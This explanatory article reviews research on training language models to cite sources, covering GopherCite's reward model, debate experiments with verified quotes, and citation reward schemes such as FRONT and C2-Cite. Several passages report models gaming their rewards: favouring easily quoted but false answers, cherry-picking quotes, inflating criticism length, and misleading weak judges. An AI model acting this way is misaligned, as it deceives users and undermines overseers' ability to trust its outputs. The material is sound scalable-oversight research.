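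An answer can be plausible or supported without being both. When someone asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing those words. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain anything. Asked for the date the pubs ran dry in a poem, GopherCite gave a plausible date in 1977, but the answer was unsupported because the verse it quoted contained no date.

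Only raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a test set could contribute training data. Menick and colleagues used 33,242 rated pairs to train a reward model with 7 billion parameters, a fortieth of GopherCite's size. For two answers with scores r_A and r_B, the usual form of this method predicts:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. The reward model was also trained to predict whether raters had marked an answer as both plausible and supported. Its input was the question, the claim and the quote, but not the full documents, so it had the same information as a rater.

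The scores had three uses:

- **Selecting answers.** GopherCite wrote up to 64 drafts from different search results, and software kept the one with the highest score.
- **Training the model.** Reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept it from producing the same kind of answer every time.
- **Declining to answer.** If the score was below a threshold, software replaced the answer with "I don't know".

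These are the shares of answers that human raters judged both plausible and supported:

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on good examples, first draft | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first draft | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Training on good examples, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The results date from 2022 and cover only two sets of 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of six to eight points. The ELI5 questions were easier than average to answer with a source, because the researchers kept only those whose top answer on Reddit contained a link. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest confidence, the best figures rose to about 90% and 80%. The reward model's scores were a better guide to when to decline than the main model's probabilities.

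The raters seem to have judged the evidence as well as the answer. Menick and colleagues also showed them the same reference answers from Natural Questions with different evidence. The answers passed 83.5% of the time with the paragraph that human annotators had chosen, 51.3% with the most similar sentence from the same article, and 3.5% with a random sentence.

Choosing among more drafts may also make answers worse. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning fell as the number of drafts increased. The reward model may have scored answers that were easy to support above answers that explained something.

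### If the raters had seen only numbers

A rater who sees only "October 2021 [2]" can't tell whether source 2 supports the date. The bare number may also make the answer seem more trustworthy than it is, as it did for ordinary chatbot users. To check the claim, the rater has to read the documents or use software that looks up the passage.

Reading the documents would take raters a long time. GopherCite could receive up to 4,096 tokens of source text, or about 3,000 words, which takes 12.5 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading that much for each of the 66,484 answers in the 33,242 pairs would take about 13,900 hours, compared with 460 hours for 100-word passages and 230 hours for 50-word quotes. The 13,900-hour figure is too high because raters would skim and some answers share a source, but a lookup would still save raters most of this time, as it does for ordinary readers.

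The reward model also needs the cited text. If it received only "[2]", it could not distinguish correct citation numbers from incorrect ones, and would mostly learn whether answers with numbers tend to be preferred.

A looked-up passage can help in training because it may include what the model would have left out of a quote. In the example of the haulier with the ten-tonne lorry, one answer says "yes" and quotes only the sentence saying that the bridge is open to all vehicles again. Neither the rater nor the reward model is shown the weight limit two sentences later, so both may score this answer highly. They could detect the conflict only if the other answer in the pair happened to quote the limit.

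### Supported but false

GopherCite's main failure was that it could give a false answer with good evidence, as when it answered that Red Bull gives you "wings". Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from people and models. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. In separate ratings of the same answers without their quotes, only 22.4% were rated truthful, and 22.2% both truthful and informative. So at least 36.9% of the answers were plausible and supported but not truthful.

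The original Gopher model, which gave no evidence, was truthful and informative 21.2% of the time, so training with quotes barely changed that figure. Gopher was truthful more often than GopherCite (31.0% of the time), but only because it gave more replies that were true and uninformative, while GopherCite had learned to always answer directly.

Many of these errors come from taking a source too literally. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters were instructed to mark answers they knew to be false as unsupported, which should have ruled this out. Their comments suggest that they noticed the problem, but the training data had not covered such cases.

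Better instructions would help only partly, because the format favours some false answers. There may be no page that denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model that has to quote can't support the true answer. It does much better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because there are articles that debunk it. A model that has to cite by number has the same problem, since it also needs a page to cite. Menick and colleagues suggest letting models argue from common sense as well.

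### Cherry-picking and claims too large for a quote

A quote can be accurate and relevant but still one-sided. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing until the reader learns that several others failed to replicate it. A model can also present one side of a live dispute as settled. Nothing in GopherCite's training discouraged this, because the reward depended on how convincing the chosen quote was, and the missing studies were not shown to the human raters or given to the reward model. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly argues that even when statements are checked one by one, a model can frame true evidence in a way that leads a person to the wrong interpretation.

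Some claims are impossible to establish with a short quote. "No US President was ever an AI researcher" follows from the biographies of all the presidents, but probably no source states it. Establishing that "Less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'" would require counting the articles that contain it.

The proposed remedy is debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim. If one model tells the haulier "yes", its opponent can quote the weight limit. The claim about presidents would stand unless the opponent could name a president who did AI research. Debate doesn't solve the foam problem, because a single article containing the word "foam" doesn't refute a statistical claim. Menick and colleagues accept that such claims need a stronger procedure.

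As a training method, debate would reward each model for convincing a judge. It should favour honest answers if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Several groups have tested whether this holds, using quotes.

### Debates with verified quotes

Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 90 seconds with a text and also saw an argument and extracts for each of two answers. The arguments did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments, which did not help either. Poor writing is unlikely to explain these results, since the arguments scored above 7 out of 10 for quality on average.

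Michael and colleagues changed the test so that judges could not read the text at all and could continue the debate for as many rounds as they wanted, though continuing slightly lowered their score. The questions were about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of highlighted quotes that the judge knew were verbatim. They compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and had twice the space.

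Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar test in which language models did all the arguing. Software compared each quote with the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and judges had instructions to trust only verified ones. This is how often judges chose the right answer:

| Who argued | Who judged | Single adviser | Debate |
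|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 54% | 76% |

Human judges in the second study got 60% right without help. The failure with GPT-4 in the first study seems to have happened because GPT-4 argued poorly. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending wrong answers.

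In the first study, human advisers quoted more of the story than human debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet judges did worse with advisers. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, even though all the text they highlighted came from the story. In about half of the wrong judgments with a single adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to get the key evidence from them. Extra verified text from one side is therefore a poor substitute for an opposing debater.

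Most chatbot users consult only one model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a single adviser. The comparison is pessimistic because that adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, which ordinary models do not set out to do.

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making models more persuasive. They generated many versions of each argument, sometimes 16 or more, and a preference model without access to the story picked the most convincing. GopherCite selected among its drafts in a similar way. With a single adviser, more persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate, because the selection helped wrong answers more than right ones. In debates, more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate. This is probably the best evidence that verifying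 quotes does not stop a model from gaming its reward, and that adding an opponent can help.

GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate when it judged arguments without quotes, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotes and no arguments. Marking quotes as unverified was less effective than it should have been, because language model judges sometimes accepted them anyway. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reuses this system, and its instructions also warn the judge not to trust words just because they are in quotation marks.

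Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the side arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotes badly, and in 26% the right answer was hard to show with quotes. An opponent can expose a cherry-picked quote only if it finds a better one. That was feasible in a short story, but the researchers leave open whether it would work with a source such as a large scientific literature.

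Debate also helps less on tasks where no text is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier work found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges in experiments with 507 participants but had mixed effects on language model judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

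All of these studies tested judges without training the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model, on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model clearly gamed its reward, as the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The critic's skill also seems to matter. Kenton and colleagues cite experiments by Elasky and colleagues (2026) in which debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

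The critic could also exploit the judge's tendency to favour longer criticisms. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, which reduced clarity somewhat. The study did not involve quotes, so training a citing model against an opponent that quotes from the same documents is a promising idea that has not been tested directly.

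### Rewards for numbered citations

For numbered citations, software can give the reward without a rater. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained Llama 2 7B this way. The model first learned from examples written by ChatGPT. It then received three separate rewards, using the scoring rules from ALCE:

- for each expected fact, +0.2 if the answer contains it and −0.2 if not;
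- for each sentence, +0.2 if the cited passages support it and −0.2 if not;
- for each citation, +0.2 if it contributes to the support and −0.2 if not.

In reinforcement learning, the model receives the reward for a citation at its closing bracket, the reward for support at the last token of the sentence, and the reward for correctness at the end of the answer. For comparison, the researchers also gave the same total as a single reward for the whole answer. In a second method, the model writes several versions of each sentence, software keeps the best, and the model trains on the finished answers.

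Here are the results, with citation F1 calculated from the published recall and precision. Both reward rows use the two methods together.

| Model | ASQA: citation F1 | ASQA: correctness | ELI5: citation F1 | ELI5: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompting only | 72.8 | 40.0 | 49.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, ChatGPT's examples | 71.2 | 35.6 | 47.6 | 12.0 |
| With a single reward | 72.0 | 37.3 | 53.0 | 11.2 |
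| With separate rewards | 77.1 | 40.1 | 60.5 | 11.5 |

A model trained on only one reward can game it. When Huang and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the model wrote longer answers that included more of the expected facts. Its correctness on ASQA rose slightly, from 40.2 to 41.3, but its citation recall fell from 77.7 to 49.5. When they rewarded only citations, citation recall rose to 79.4 and correctness fell to 39.8. The loss in correctness was larger on a dataset whose answers are lists, where the share of expected items the model gave fell from 17.5 to 12.6.

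The combined reward also has a weakness, because it adds points instead of averaging them. "Cars returned in October 2021 [2]" earns 0.6 if the date is the only expected fact. Adding "The repairs cost £4.2 million [3]" brings the total to 1.0, although the resident didn't ask about the cost. A five-sentence limit restricted such additions on ASQA and ELI5 when software was choosing between sentences. The trained model's answers were longer than ChatGPT's on ASQA (51 tokens against 38) but slightly shorter on ELI5, so there is no clear sign that it exploited this weakness. SelfCite, which calculates its reward for citations by removing text from the input, had a similar problem with length.

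A more serious concern is that the entailment model TRUE both supplied the rewards and scored the final results. A similar arrangement inflated scores in ALCE. TRUE also gives higher scores to copied text, and the researchers noticed that their model's answers followed the wording of the passages more closely after training. Some of the gain is probably real, but human ratings would be needed to tell how much.

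On ExpertQA, which was not part of the training, support rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, while the automatically estimated share of claims that are factual stayed at about 84%. Rewarding support seems to have improved it without making the model more truthful, much as with GopherCite.

The researchers also read 30 answers, and their percentages imply that they found 19 citation errors. In 12 of these, the model had misread one passage or combined several wrongly. In six, it had added an irrelevant citation. In one, it had reported a passage correctly but given the wrong number. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that reading the passages was a much bigger problem for this model than choosing the right number.

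*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses a reward that is harder to inflate. A small model searches for the paper that belongs at a given point in a scientific text. It must choose exactly one, so it can't raise its score by adding citations. The reward is 1 if the original author cited that paper and 0 otherwise. But an equally good paper also gets 0, so the model learns to guess what authors cite, which is only roughly the same as finding the best evidence.

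### Quoting first, then citing by number

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines the two formats. Its method, FRONT, first copies supporting quotes from the documents, each with its document number, and then writes an answer with ordinary numbered citations to those documents. The quotes are meant to guide the answer and show the reader where to look within each document.

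The training data consisted of nearly 8,000 answers from ChatGPT, which also picked out the supporting quotes. A filter trained on human judgments removed answers with weak citations. In a second stage, the model saw the same quotes followed by two different answers, one good and one written by a weak model, and learned to prefer the good one. The researchers added this stage because the answers did not always agree with the quotes before them. This is further evidence that writing the quote first doesn't ensure the model uses it.

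These are the citation F1 scores for Llama 2 7B:

| Training | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered citations only | 65.6 | 41.2 |
| Quotes first | 67.4 | 46.2 |
| Quotes first, plus the second stage | 73.6 | 56.9 |

Learning to quote first added 1.8 and 5.0 points, and the second stage added 6.2 and 10.7. The version without quotes never went through a second stage, so it might have improved just as much with one. The good and weak answers probably also differed in many ways, and the model may have learned to avoid general faults in the weak ones, such as missing citations. The benefit of quoting itself is therefore unclear and may be modest.

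FRONT did not use TRUE as a reward, so its scores are less open to the objection that a model is grading its own training. But some of its quotes were not real. Human annotators gave them an average authenticity score of 0.94 on ASQA and 0.92 on ELI5, where 1 means that every quote came from the named document. FRONT relied on training alone to keep its quotes authentic, and checking each quote against its document would have caught most of the failures.

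### Giving the number a meaning

The label [2] looks the same to a language model in every input, whatever the second passage contains. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted to reflect how the token behaves in text. The vectors for "[", "2" and "]" contain nothing about the passage the label refers to. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2-Cite* that models therefore treat citation labels as placeholders and often choose the wrong one.

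Their method turns each label into a single token and builds its vector from the passage it stands for. If passage i has N tokens with vectors e₁ to e_N, the label's vector is their average:

cᵢ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

While the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be a word or a citation. For a citation, the model converts its current internal state into a vector z and compares it with every label:

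P(label i) = exp(cᵢ · z) / (exp(c₁ · z) + exp(c₂ · z) + …)

The product cᵢ · z is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, so the model tends to cite the passage whose content best matches what it has just written. It can choose only among the supplied passages, so it cannot cite an invalid number. Training also makes the words after a citation depend more on the citation token.

The fairest test compares Llama 3 8B with and without the method on the same training data. The method raised average citation F1 over three datasets from 32.8 to 53.2, and on ASQA from 47.1 to 75.3. When Yu and colleagues restored ordinary label vectors and kept the rest of the method, citation F1 on ASQA fell to 48.8, so nearly all of the gain there depended on tying the label to its passage. The same change lowered correctness on ASQA from 48.8 to 40.9. They had found that training on answers with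 citations can make the answers worse, and their method seems to avoid this.

Averaging ignores word order. Suppose a false passage has the same words as passage 2 but with the months swapped, so that it says the Tarn Street bridge reopened to pedestrians in October and cars returned in June. If the method averages ordinary word vectors, as it appears to, the two passages' labels get the same vector. The label then reflects the passage's topic but not its claims. The model can still read both passages in full, but the step that picks the number can't distinguish them.

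Yu and colleagues report that the method beats FRONT by 5.8% on citation F1 (an average of 53.2 against 50.3) and by 17.4% on correctness, both in relative terms. The citation lead depends on how well they reproduced FRONT. Their version, built on the newer Llama 3 8B, scored 51.2 on ELI5, compared with 54.8 for the new method. FRONT's own paper reports 56.9 with the older Llama 2 7B, which is higher than both. The model with three separate rewards reached 60.5 on ELI5 in 2024, but on different test questions and with TRUE used both to train the model and to score its citations. The published scores therefore don't establish which of the three methods cites best.
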